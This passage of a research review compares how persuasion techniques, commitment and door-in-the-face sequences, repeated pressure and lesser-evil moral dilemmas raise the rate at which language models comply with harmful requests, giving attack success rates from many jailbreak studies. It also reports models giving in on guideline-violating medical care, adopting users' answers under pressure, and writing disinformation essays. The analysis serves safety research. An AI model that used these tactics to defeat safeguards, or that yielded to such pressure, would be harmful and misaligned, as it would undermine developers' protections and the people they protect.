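Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, reduced the forty techniques to six categories:

- logical and evidential persuasion
- authority and social norms
- emotion, reciprocity and commitment
- repetition of the instruction
- urgency and scarcity
- manipulation and coercion

The taxonomy puts appeals to bad consequences in its last category, which it describes as the most overtly adversarial form of persuasion. That description fits a threat better than an outreach worker's argument. An annotator could reasonably put a calm harm-reduction appeal under logical persuasion instead.

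Persuasion is also only one of seven families in their scheme, and the same prompts could fit two others. Requests that cite a legitimate purpose, such as research, belong with impersonation and fictional scenarios. Prompts that combine a legitimate objective with a harmful one, as lesser-evil appeals often do, belong with goal conflicts. The same argument could therefore get any of four labels, depending on which feature the annotator noticed.

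Giarrusso and colleagues applied the scheme to 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students tried to jailbreak Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Jailbreaks succeeded in 36 of the 250 conversations that involved persuasion (14.4%) and in 7 of the 110 that used no particular technique (6.4%). The eight-point difference does not isolate the effect of persuasion, because students chose their own techniques, most conversations had several labels, and some tasks were much easier than others. A few tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word, did not involve harmful help.

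Some schemes have no obvious place for an argument from consequences. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) uses principles of influence in the tradition of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as reciprocity and scarcity. These describe pressures that make people agree, and a harm-reduction appeal need not involve any of them. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses similar labels for conversations in which one AI agent seeks another's approval. Authority appeared in 87% of the persuasion transcripts and manipulation in 52%. A lesser-evil appeal would probably count as manipulation there, or as coercion, which the study examines separately.

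Other schemes are too coarse to isolate these arguments. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) adapts six techniques from the original forty, and the three appeals would again fall mainly under logical appeal. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (2026), a study of automated attacks, has a single category for all persuasion. One of its two examples is an appeal to the bad consequences of withholding information. An argument from consequences is therefore typical persuasion in that scheme, but its results can't be separated from those of flattery or claims of authority.

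Research on persuasion outside jailbreaking offers closer matches. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) has five techniques, including appeals to the listener's moral values and appeals to empathy with vulnerable people. Many harm-reduction appeals would fit one or both of these, although neither requires a claim about what the model's help would change.

*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) has labels for appeals to fear, for false dilemmas and for consequential oversimplification, which roughly means exaggerating the chain of events that would follow from an action. The false-dilemma label fits many lesser-evil appeals, since the user typically claims that the only alternative to helping is a catastrophe. But an annotator who applies it also judges that the speaker left out some other option, and in a real emergency there may not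 be one. Anyone who used this label to collect lesser-evil appeals would therefore miss the sound ones.

### Searching for data without a label

Readers therefore cannot look up a success rate for harm-reduction appeals under that name. The nearest substitute is the figure for logical appeal, but readers can learn very little about a small part of a broad category from the category's average. Suppose that one in ten of the logical appeals in the *PsychoSafe* test had been harm-reduction appeals. The overall success rate would be 59.3% if all of them had failed and 65.9% of the rest had succeeded, or if all of them had succeeded along with 54.8% of the rest.

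Benchmarks tend to test only five techniques, which widens the gap. *SORRY-Bench* uses logical appeal, misrepresentation, evidence-based persuasion, authority endorsement and expert endorsement. It omits negative emotional appeal, framing, shared values and threats. *HarmBench* likewise covers only the top five from the 2024 ranking. That ranking was based on one model, GPT-3.5, and averaged across subjects even though the order varied by subject. As a result, there has been little testing of whether techniques that did poorly on GPT-3.5 in 2023 work better on newer models.

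A researcher could instead relabel existing prompts. Zeng and colleagues published their taxonomy but release the prompts only to researchers who apply. The conversations Giarrusso and colleagues collected are public, though mostly in Italian.

Leaving the labeling to a model would be risky. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 successful jailbreak conversations without the final reply and asked which techniques were likely to make the target comply. At the level of detail where persuasion has six categories, GPT-5 found an average of 14% of the labels that people had assigned, and 20% when given the taxonomy. Human annotators would do better if they were asked what the user said would follow from a refusal, a question that none of these schemes includes directly.

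## How authority, commitment and repeated pressure compare

The 2024 ranking of forty techniques had no matched controls. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested every persuasive prompt against a matched control. None of its seven techniques is an argument about consequences, but the results show how much ordinary social pressure raises compliance, and the effect of harm-reduction and lesser-evil appeals can usefully be compared with that.

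### Seven principles and their controls

The Wharton School study tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In every conversation, the user asked for help making one of six regulated substances, each from a different class, such as opiates, stimulants and steroids. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all. The seven principles are those of Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the study.

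| Principle | What the persuasive version relies on | Matched control | With persuasion | Lift (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | A famous expert makes the request | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Commitment | The model has just granted a milder, related request | 47% | 83% | +36 |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% | +7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% | +7 |
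| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| Social proof | Many other people ask the same thing | 57% | 76% | +19 |
| Unity | The request comes from a family member | 23% | 45% | +22 |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% | +16 |

Compliance rose under all seven principles on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Because the controls were matched, differences in length, tone or context can't explain the rise.

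Meincke and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking of the principles, because the effects varied widely with the wording of each prompt. They also varied between models and substances. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the family-member version of the unity prompt raised Haiku's compliance from 6% to 66% for one steroid. The average lift for unity was 22 points over 18 combinations of model and substance, so the other 17 must have averaged about 20.

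A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers that left out essentials such as quantities, and full answers. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, the headline rates count partial and full answers together, so a lift of 16 points does not mean 16 more complete recipes in every hundred conversations. The judge's ratings correlated fairly strongly with those of two human raters, at about 0.73. But the raters checked only 70 conversations, an average of five for each of the 14 types of prompt, which is too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate on the persuasive prompts and the controls.

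The researchers first tested every candidate substance in a pilot and kept only those on which models neither always refused nor always complied. This selection left room for persuasion to increase compliance, but persuasion may raise compliance much less on requests that models almost never grant.

Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when a newer model detects a persuasion tactic, so they had to make their appeals more subtle. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". The 16-point lift therefore comes from prompts written by people who had learned what to avoid. Someone who flattered or hurried a model in an obvious way might not raise compliance at all, or might lower it.

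### Compared with simply asking

Lift over a matched control does not show whether persuasion works better than asking outright, but the study seems to contain the figure needed to find out. In the commitment condition, the persuasive element is an earlier exchange, and the final question stays the same. The natural control is that question with nothing before it, as in the researchers' published example. If they built every commitment control this way, 47% is the compliance rate for bare requests, and it can serve as a baseline for all seven principles because the models and substances were the same throughout.

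| Principle | Matched control, compared with the bare request | Persuasive version, compared with the bare request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | −22 points | −12 points |
| Commitment | 0 | +36 |
| Liking | −28 | −21 |
| Reciprocity | −23 | −16 |
| Scarcity | +7 | +16 |
| Social proof | +10 | +29 |
| Unity | −24 | −2 |

By this measure, four of the seven persuasive versions did worse than the bare request. Unity's shortfall is too small to mean much, since rounding could account for about half of it. The other three shortfalls are far larger than chance would produce with 9,000 conversations behind each rate. The seven persuasive versions together average about four points more than the bare request, but only because of commitment. The other six average 46%, a point below the bare request.

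Adding a persuasive element to a message made the models more likely to comply, but in several cases they complied less with that message than with a plain question. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a malicious user with no technical skill can raise compliance through well-known tactics such as fabricated authority. Their figures for commitment, social proof and scarcity support this conclusion, but their figures for authority do not, because a plain question got more compliance than a message citing a famous expert.

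The extra context in the controls probably made the models less likely to comply. The controls for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity had compliance rates between 19% and 25%, roughly half the rate for the bare request. They surrounded the question with odd details, such as a stranger who walks up and asks it. Replacing the stranger with an expert or a relative reversed part of the drop. Jordan's experiment on Haiku, in which a harmless warm-up question nearly eliminated compliance, shows a similar effect with different requests.

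The controls for scarcity and social proof got more compliance than the bare request. In the published example, the social proof control already included a claim that the subject often comes up in university courses. This is close to a counterfactual appeal, since it implies that people can get the knowledge without the model. Compliance with this control was 57%, 10 percentage points above the bare request. The comparison wasn't designed to test the claim, and the prompts also differed in other ways, so the claim may not have caused the increase.

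Authority had ranked near the top on GPT-3.5 in 2023, but GPT-3.5 refused all the bare requests, so no technique could do worse than plain asking. Authority can also take several forms. In the Wharton study, the expert asked the question personally, and did not vouch for anyone or give an order. Rank may have its own effect. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that in simulated conversations, AI agents with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests.

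### The 2025 pilot

The Wharton group's first experiment found a larger effect. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before it answers. In some conversations the user asked the model to call them a jerk, and in the others the user asked how to make restricted substances. The model complied with 33.3% of the control requests and 72.0% of the requests that used persuasion.

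For the insult, the plain request succeeded 19% of the time, and every persuasive version did better, from 23% for reciprocity to 100% for commitment. But the measured effect of persuasion depended heavily on the baseline. Social proof reached 96%, which was 77 points above the plain request but only six points above its own control. That control included the user's assurance that an insult would be all right, which may have been enough by itself to get the model to comply. The assurance is also a sensible reason to comply, because calling a willing person a jerk does hardly any harm.

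The average lift fell from about 39 points in the pilot to 16 in the main study. The requests and prompts changed along with the models, and Meincke and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the pilot's easier request. The fall may still be good news about newer models, which is how Knowledge at Wharton interprets it.

### Starting with a small request or a large one

In the main study, commitment is the only principle whose lift over the matched control is apparently also its lift over the bare request. Psychologists call it the foot-in-the-door technique, because a small request opens the way for a larger one. Jordan reports that on GPT-5 mini alone, it raised the share of replies that were not refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%. Jordan also cites two earlier studies in which attackers moved step by step from innocent requests to harmful ones and reached average attack success rates of 84%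 to 94%. These rates can't be compared directly with a lift, but they suggest that the technique works on other requests too.

Commitment is usually thought to work on people because they like to act consistently with what they have already done. A language model may simply be continuing a pattern, since the conversation already contains a full answer to a similar question. The reciprocity prompts offer a rough check, because in the published example the user supplies notes on the same milder substance as in the commitment example. Compliance with the later request was only 31%, against 83% when the model had written the earlier answer itself. This suggests that related material in the conversation is not enough to produce the higher rate, but the comparison is loose because the two sets of prompts differ in other respects.

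Jordan studied the opposite order, the door-in-the-face technique, on nine models in August 2026. In the classic experiment on people, in 1975, the technique raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan's 60 requests for critical opinions gave these results:

| Model | Asked directly | After refusing a larger request | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
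| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are small enough to be chance, but the others are too large for that, and they include both increases and decreases in compliance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the direct request at similar rates, yet the same manoeuvre more than doubled Opus 5's compliance and nearly eliminated Gemini 3.1 Pro's. An average over the nine models would hide this difference. Jordan chose questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused, but measured its direct compliance again for the experiment, so the selection does not explain Opus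 5's large gain.

To find out what caused the changes, Jordan also had each model refuse a large request on an unrelated subject before it got the smaller one. This lowered compliance significantly on five models and raised it only on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. When the refused request was on the same subject, compliance was higher than in that condition on all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Backing down from a larger demand therefore seems to raise compliance a little on every model, but on several models having just refused something lowers it by more.

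That fits another result Jordan cites, from a multilingual test of how well models resist attacks in multi-turn conversations. Attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first response was a refusal. Part of that gap must come from the requests themselves, since a model is more likely to refuse the worst ones at the start and to keep refusing them.

None of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic, so they give no sign that the models recognized the door-in-the-face technique. However, a model may not mention everything that influenced its reply. Meincke and Shapiro, by contrast, describe open resistance.

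None of the 60 questions asked for harmful help. When Jordan tried the technique on public benchmark requests that six of the models sometimes refused, it did not significantly increase compliance on any of the six models. The largest increase was four points, on GPT-5 mini, and compliance on Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. Most of the benchmark requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code, and smaller versions of them would be too.

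Changing the kind of answer requested had a far greater effect. Jordan rewrote 265 requests to ask for explanations, and models always answered 263 of them. Based on their record with the originals, that number would have been only about 29 if the rewriting had made no difference. Jordan did not test rewrites that changed the wording but kept the usable content, so some of the increase may come from the new wording, though it is hard to believe that much of it does.

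Harm-reduction appeals often come with a milder request. Jordan's result suggests that, for requests that are not plainly harmful, the milder request could be enough to stop the model from refusing, even if the argument had no effect.

### Whether wording matters when the user keeps pushing

Many people respond to a refusal by repeating the request more forcefully, rather than changing it or building up to it. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in emergency medicine. A Gemini model played a patient who wanted an opioid for back pain, an antibiotic for a viral infection or a brain scan for an ordinary migraine. Nineteen models, including that same Gemini model, played the doctor, with instructions to follow guidelines that advise against all three. Giving in meant providing bad medical care rather than illicit help.

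The patient pressed for ten exchanges using one of five tactics: expressing fear, telling stories about other people, challenging the doctor's judgement, treating the matter as settled, or citing supposed research. Across 1,425 conversations, the doctor gave in between 35.1% and 39.3% of the time, depending on the tactic, and no two tactics differed significantly. The rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%.

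Peng and colleagues infer that a model vulnerable to one form of pressure is generally vulnerable to all. The gap of 4.2 points between the best and worst tactics is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Seven models gave in less than 10% of the time and three at least 88% of the time, so tactics had little room to make a difference on them. If the whole gap came from the other nine models, it would be about nine points on those models. The patient was also equally persistent in every condition. No patient asked only once or kept asking without a tactic, so we can't tell how much either persistence or the tactics contributed.

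What the patient wanted made more difference. The doctor gave in 44.0% of the time for scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. Fear was the tactic closest to a lesser-evil appeal, since the patient dwelt on what might happen without the treatment. It was the most successful of the five tactics for scans, at 50.5%, and the least successful for opioids, at 22.1%, perhaps because a scan could find the brain tumour that a frightened patient imagines, while an opioid would do nothing about a hidden disease. Each of the two fear figures comes from 95 conversations, so the pattern could also be chance, but it is a reason to be careful with averages that include requests an argument does not suit.

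*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) separated wording from persistence more cleanly. It studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user, by asking eight models 200 questions and then pushing three times for a particular answer. Depending on the question, that answer was a factual error, an opinion or a choice about the user's personal life. None of the pushes sought harmful help. Each push had the same wording in all 13 conditions, but in twelve of them an opening sentence added a logical fallacy or an emotion.

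Plain repetition worked at least as well as any other approach. Models ended up adopting the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 13.2% with an emotional opening and 12.9% with a fallacious one. When Yang and colleagues compared results for the same model and question, fallacious openings lowered the rate by 3.6 percentage points relative to plain repetition and emotional ones lowered it by 3.2, both statistically significant differences.

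Two of the eight fallacies, the appeal to consequences and the false dilemma, resemble harm-reduction and lesser-evil appeals. The 12.9% is a combined rate for all eight, including authority and popularity, so it is not the rate for either of those two. The researchers also used only a stock sentence for each fallacy, placed before the push, and a user with a detailed and relevant argument might do better.

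The type of question mattered far more than the tactic. AI models adopted the user's answer in only 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, but in 77.0% of those about personal choices. To measure each factor's importance, Yang and colleagues removed it from a statistical model and recorded how much the fit worsened, on a scale where a perfect fit is 1. The fit fell by 0.485 without the type of question, 0.139 without the identity of the AI model, and 0.009 without the tactic.

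Repetition also added little after the first push. Of the concessions that lasted to the end, 84.0% came at the first push, 9.3% at the second and 6.6% at the third. When pressure worked, a single confident statement from the user was usually enough. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports another test of repetition, again with no harmful request involved, in which seven models affirmed a repeated false statement in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their replies.

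On hard logic puzzles, most concessions came when models could not solve the puzzle. They gave in 35.5% of the time on those puzzles and 3.5% of the time on puzzles they could reliably solve. A model faced with a harm-reduction appeal is like a model that cannot solve the puzzle, because it cannot check whether the user will really go ahead without help. But it can believe the user and still refuse, and the puzzle test does not measure how often it would.

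Only one of these studies of sustained pressure used requests that a developer would class as harmful. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who pressed another model to write a persuasive essay against established facts. The six topics ranged from creationism to Holocaust denial. Such essays are disinformation. They contain no operational content, so their harm lies in what readers come to believe. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5 each played both roles, sometimes against a copy of itself.

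The target wrote an essay in 155 of the 540 conversations (about 29%). The rate again varied greatly by topic, with essays in 53 of 90 conversations on creationism and one of 90 on Holocaust denial. A conversation counted as a success if any of its five replies contained an essay, so the 29% figure is closer to an attack success rate than to a compliance rate for single replies. It also includes at least five conversations about climate change in which Opus wrote the essay only with a note calling it one-sided. The judge counted these as successes, which seems right, since anyone could delete the note before sharing the essay.

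The results also depended on which model did the persuading. Opus wrote the essay in 30% of conversations when Grok played the user, 58% when Qwen did and 65% when a second copy of Opus did. Yang and colleagues found that wording hardly matters, but they used fixed sentences. The persuading models could invent new arguments after each refusal, which may explain the difference. Some of these arguments were about consequences, including the claim that refusing would itself do harm by keeping readers from judging a position. Others were about what other AI systems do, a type of claim that had no effect in the Wharton group's tests, according to Meincke and Shapiro.

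But the persuading models also had instructions to recast the essay as fiction if the target refused early on. Opus and Qwen did this reliably and Grok rarely did, so the fictional framing may explain why Opus and Qwen succeeded more often. Some persuaders also declined to argue for the most offensive positions, which made their targets look more resistant than they were. To separate the effect of the arguments from that of the fiction, an experiment would need one persuader that can argue but can't change the form of the request, and another that only repeats the request.

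## Lesser-evil dilemmas and appeals to moral duty

Chua and colleagues ran the closest test so far of the lesser-evil appeal. In their method, TRIAL, the attacker places a harmful request inside a moral dilemma and argues over several messages that refusing would be worse than helping. They used only this kind of argument, whereas the persuading models in the essay experiment could mix claims about consequences with fiction and any other tactic.

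### Success on eight models

The main experiment tested eight target models from 2023 to early 2025 on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrote the arguments for helping. The dilemmas were utilitarian, meaning they compared the options by the total harm each would do. Each conversation ended when a judge model classified a reply as a success or after six messages, so the results are attack success rates.

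Chua and colleagues also ran eight other attacks, five of which appear below. Three are multi-turn. ActorAttack approaches the subject through related people and things, Jigsaw Puzzles splits the request into fragments, and FITD uses the foot-in-the-door technique. PAIR uses a single message but is allowed five attempts. The last column shows the persuasion method of Zeng and colleagues, limited to logical appeal.

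| Target model | Lesser-evil dilemmas | ActorAttack | Jigsaw Puzzles | FITD | PAIR | One-message persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4-Plus | 87% | 47% | 79% | 29% | 64% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 50% | 67% | 69% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 28% | 49% | 12% | 19% | 3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 52% | 54% | 64% | 27% | 76% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 39% | 5% | 38% | 39% | 1% |
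| GPT-4 | 34% | 30% | 42% | 26% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 49% | 43% | 12% | 63% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 37% | 1% | 29% | 2% | 3% |
| Average | 50% | 42% | 44% | 30% | 41% | 4% |

The dilemmas beat one-message persuasion on every model, by between 7 and 87 points. Their lead over the other multi-turn attacks is much less secure, since at least one of those attacks did better on Vicuna, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude. The dilemmas beat Jigsaw Puzzles by 6.5 points on average, but results ranged from 20 points behind on GPT-3.5 to 41 ahead on GPT-4o, so a different choice of eight models could easily have reversed the average lead.

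Chua and colleagues report that ActorAttack succeeded on 37% of requests to Claude 3.7 and FITD on 29%. Only Jigsaw Puzzles really failed. These results contradict their claim that multi-turn methods fail against well-defended models such as this one. The dilemmas' low success rate of 14% on Claude therefore shows some resistance to these particular dilemmas, not to long conversations in general.

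The highest rate, 87%, was against GLM-4-Plus, which also wrote the arguments. Arguments may work better on the model that wrote them, as seemed to happen when one copy of Claude Opus asked another for essays. But GLM-4-Plus was easy to jailbreak even without moral arguments. An attack that disguises the request as a puzzle reached 83% on it.

### How stable the figures are

Chua and colleagues later repeated the test on 50 of the 100 requests, as a baseline for measuring defences. Success on Llama fell from 70% to 36%. The choice of requests can't explain the drop, because the first run had only 30 failures, and even if all 30 had been among the 50, the success rate would have been 40%. Success on GLM-4-Plus fell from 87% to 72%, also below the lowest rate that the choice of requests could produce, which was 74%. Unless the set-up changed between runs, both models must have refused some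 requests that they had answered the first time. Success on GPT-4o rose from 46% to 56%. The repeat result on Llama was the same as ActorAttack's, at 36%.

TRIAL scored higher on three other sets of requests, but these results are weaker evidence than they look. For two of the sets, Chua and colleagues tested only Llama, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus, chosen because the dilemmas had done well on them. On JailbreakBench, the dilemmas average 70% over these four models and ActorAttack 41%. Over the other four, the dilemmas average 31% and ActorAttack 43%. The comparison on the two sets favoured the dilemmas, as was likely when it covered only the first four models.

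The scoring changed as well. On GPT-4o, one-message persuasion's score rose from 1% on JailbreakBench to 23% on HarmBench, 42% on AdvBench and 66% on a set from a 2024 competition. The last two figures are average harmfulness scores, which give partial credit for partial answers. That accounts for some of the rise, so the large gap between dilemmas and persuasion in the main table depends partly on a strict judge. On the competition set, the gap on GPT-4o was 29 points instead of 45. The paper's text also describes GPT-4o as the one disappointing result on HarmBench, but its table gives GPT-4o 86%, the joint highest, and this conflict is unexplained.

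### What the dilemmas add to the bare request

The main table has no column for bare requests, but a smaller test of reasoning models does. It used 100 requests from StrongREJECT.

| Reasoning model | Bare request | One-message persuasion | Lesser-evil dilemmas | Increase over bare request (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0% | 1% | 6% | +6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 6% | 32% | +26 |
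| Qwen3-32B | 3% | 23% | 46% | +43 |

These increases are large on two of the three models, and an attacker would care about them whatever their cause. But they reflect the combined effect of the moral argument, the story around it, the use of up to six messages, and the judge having up to six replies to examine.

### Separating the argument from the conversation

Attacks also succeed more often over several messages when they make no moral argument. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded on 86% of requests over five turns and 35% in a single turn. *MultiBreak* compared single messages with conversations that pursued the same harmful aims. Six-turn conversations raised success by up to 44.8% in the categories where single messages did worst. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length. The attacker in *AutoAdv* revised its approach after every reply, so each turn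 was also another try, and the single messages in *MultiBreak* came from a separate attack method.

The back-and-forth may not be necessary. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages, which often did as well as the originals or better. This suggests that the content and the number of tries matter more than the conversation itself. PAIR's results fit this. With five tries at a single message, it averaged 41%, about the same as ActorAttack, and beat the dilemmas by 24 points on Vicuna and 40 on GPT-3.5.

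Differences in budget and scoring can produce a lead as large as TRIAL's. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with each attack's usual settings and then with the same limits for all. TRIAL was not among them, but FITD was, and so was ActorBreaker, apparently a later version of ActorAttack. On GPT-4o, cutting the budget from 50 exchanges to 10 and allowing no restarts lowered ActorBreaker's success rate from 64.8% to 30.8%. FITD barely needed the larger budget, but its success rate depended on its own lenient judge, falling from 86.8% to 17.6% when two further judges also had to agree.

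| Attack on GPT-4o | Own budget and judge | Equal budgets, three judges agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. When rankings shift this much, an average lead of six to nine points over two rivals is very weak evidence of an argument's quality.

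The TRIAL comparison has an imbalance of this kind. The judge apparently checked every reply in a dilemma conversation and stopped at the first success. For ActorAttack, a separate scoring model first picked one reply, and the JailbreakBench judge checked only that one. If the judge wrongly counted 2% of harmless replies as successes, six checks would produce a false success on about 11% of requests, and one check on 2%. Nobody has measured the judge's error rate on these conversations, so the real advantage could be smaller or larger.

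Some of TRIAL's success may also come from commitment, meaning that the model has already agreed to something, whether or not it was a moral judgement. A TRIAL conversation gets the model to take a position early on, and in the Wharton experiments an earlier concession alone raised compliance by 36 points.

### Four moral theories, similar results

Chua and colleagues also wrote dilemmas based on three other theories. Care ethics centers on responsibility for people who depend on us. In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do. In deontology, the ethics of duty, some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results.

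| Basis of the dilemma | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 70% | 76% | 46% | 64% |
| Care | 63% | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Virtue | 61% | 79% | 54% | 65% |
| Duty | 58% | 78% | 53% | 63% |

The utilitarian version is the most effective of the four on Llama, but the least effective on GPT-4o, at 46% against 53% to 61% for the others, and on DeepSeek-V3, where it is last by two points. A lesser-evil appeal is a utilitarian argument, so if its reasoning were what made models comply, the utilitarian version should have done best on those two models as well.

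The four versions did about equally well, and that finding is firmer than their exact order. With 100 requests per figure, a gap of less than about 14 points between two versions could be chance, and only one gap on GPT-4o is wider than that. GPT-4o's utilitarian figure also changed by ten points in the repeat run.

Chua and colleagues take this to mean that the weakness lies in moral reasoning itself, not in any one theory. They also examined the internals of two models and trained a defence on that basis. But the similar rates are equally compatible with moral reasoning having little effect. All four versions used the same model to make the arguments, the same six-message limit and the same judge, and any of these could have produced similar rates.

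The versions also differ less in ethical theory than their names suggest, and more in other ways. Chua and colleagues print one example of each, all derived from a request for a defamatory article about a US president. In the care example, relatives and neighbours suffer if the main character refuses, so it too is a lesser-evil appeal. The duty example changes the subject to a journalist who holds classified information about a senator. In the virtue example, the harmful option is to stay silent while others publish.

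Each printed dilemma is also fiction. The disaster threatens people in the story, and the model has to say what an invented character should do. OpenAI's rules address a different claim, that real people will die if the model refuses. Fiction alone doesn't seem to be enough, because DeepInception, a one-message attack built on nested fiction, averaged only 7% on the same eight models. But Chua and colleagues did not test fiction alone over six messages.

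A proper control would be the same conversation with a non-moral dilemma. The attacking model, the number of messages, the story and the harmful request would stay the same, but the character would choose between, for example, a cheaper option and a faster one. If the success rate stayed near 50%, the moral argument would be contributing almost nothing. If it fell to 10%, the argument would account for most of the effect. Chua and colleagues wrote harmless dilemmas, but used them only to study how models represent such prompts internally. Those dilemmas contained no harmful request, so they can't serve as this control.

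### A single-message test with better controls

*Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* comes much nearer to having that control. In it, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a one-sentence conflict to harmful requests from five public sets, with no story and no second message. They tried eight kinds of conflict on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and sampled ten replies to each prompt. The rates are averages over those replies, so repeated tries do not inflate them. Taking a simple average over the five sets gives:

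| What the prompt added to the request | Average success rate | Increase over bare request (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (bare request) | 9.6% | |
| The same format without a conflict | 9.7% | 0 |
| Being helpful against being harmless | 46.6% | +37 |
| Harm to one person against greater harm to many | 45.9% | +36 |
| Rewards or penalties for the model itself | 45.0% | +35 |
| A complete answer against a short one | 41.4% | +32 |
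| Honesty against privacy | 41.0% | +31 |
| Public benefit against individual rights | 36.0% | +26 |
| Immediate harm if the model refuses | 31.2% | +22 |
| Human warmth against machine detachment | 31.1% | +22 |

The classic lesser-evil dilemma, which weighs harm to one person against greater harm to many, raised jailbreak success by 36 points. The format alone had no effect, so the conflict between the two harms must have caused the increase. This is the best available evidence that a lesser-evil claim can raise compliance by itself, without a long conversation.

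The result is much weaker evidence that the morality of the claim matters. A conflict between completeness and brevity has no moral content, and it worked nearly as well. So did promising the model a reward, which is closer to a bribe than an argument. Claiming that refusal would cause immediate harm is also a lesser-evil appeal, and it tied for last. The averages for appeals that involve harm to others therefore overlap completely with the averages for conflicts that don't.

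Liu and colleagues say that sacrificing one for many was consistently the strongest of their four dilemmas, but it led on only two of the five request sets. The dilemma offering the model a reward led on the other three, by about a point each time.

The non-moral prompts are imperfect controls because they came with an instruction about which side of the conflict to favour, and a model may simply have followed it. The success rate may also count cases where QwQ wrote harmful material in its reasoning but refused in its final answer. The effect also varies a lot between models. On Llama-Nemotron 8B, combining all four dilemmas raised the success rate by an average of only 12 points, from a much higher starting level. On three small models with additional safety training, the combination succeeded on fewer than 2% of requests.

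### Changing a model's moral opinion

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that social pressure moved models toward harmful moral conclusions about as often as toward beneficial ones. Nine models answered moral questions while a nudge, such as a claim about what an authority or the majority thought, pushed them one way or the other. They followed harmful nudges 37.1% of the time and beneficial ones 36.8%. An instruction to judge independently cut both rates to about 17%. If lesser-evil appeals worked by changing a model's moral judgement, models should be easier to move toward good conclusions than bad ones, which these results don't show. The study tested social pressure rather than arguments, so a good argument might still work better in one direction, but the results show that models can change their moral answers without being given a moral reason.

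Arguments seem to work better when the right answer is unclear. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), persuasion changed the choices of two small models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, in almost half of ambiguous dilemmas but had little effect in clear-cut ones. Someone making a lesser-evil appeal tries to make a very clear-cut case, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, ambiguous by adding a disaster that would follow from refusing.

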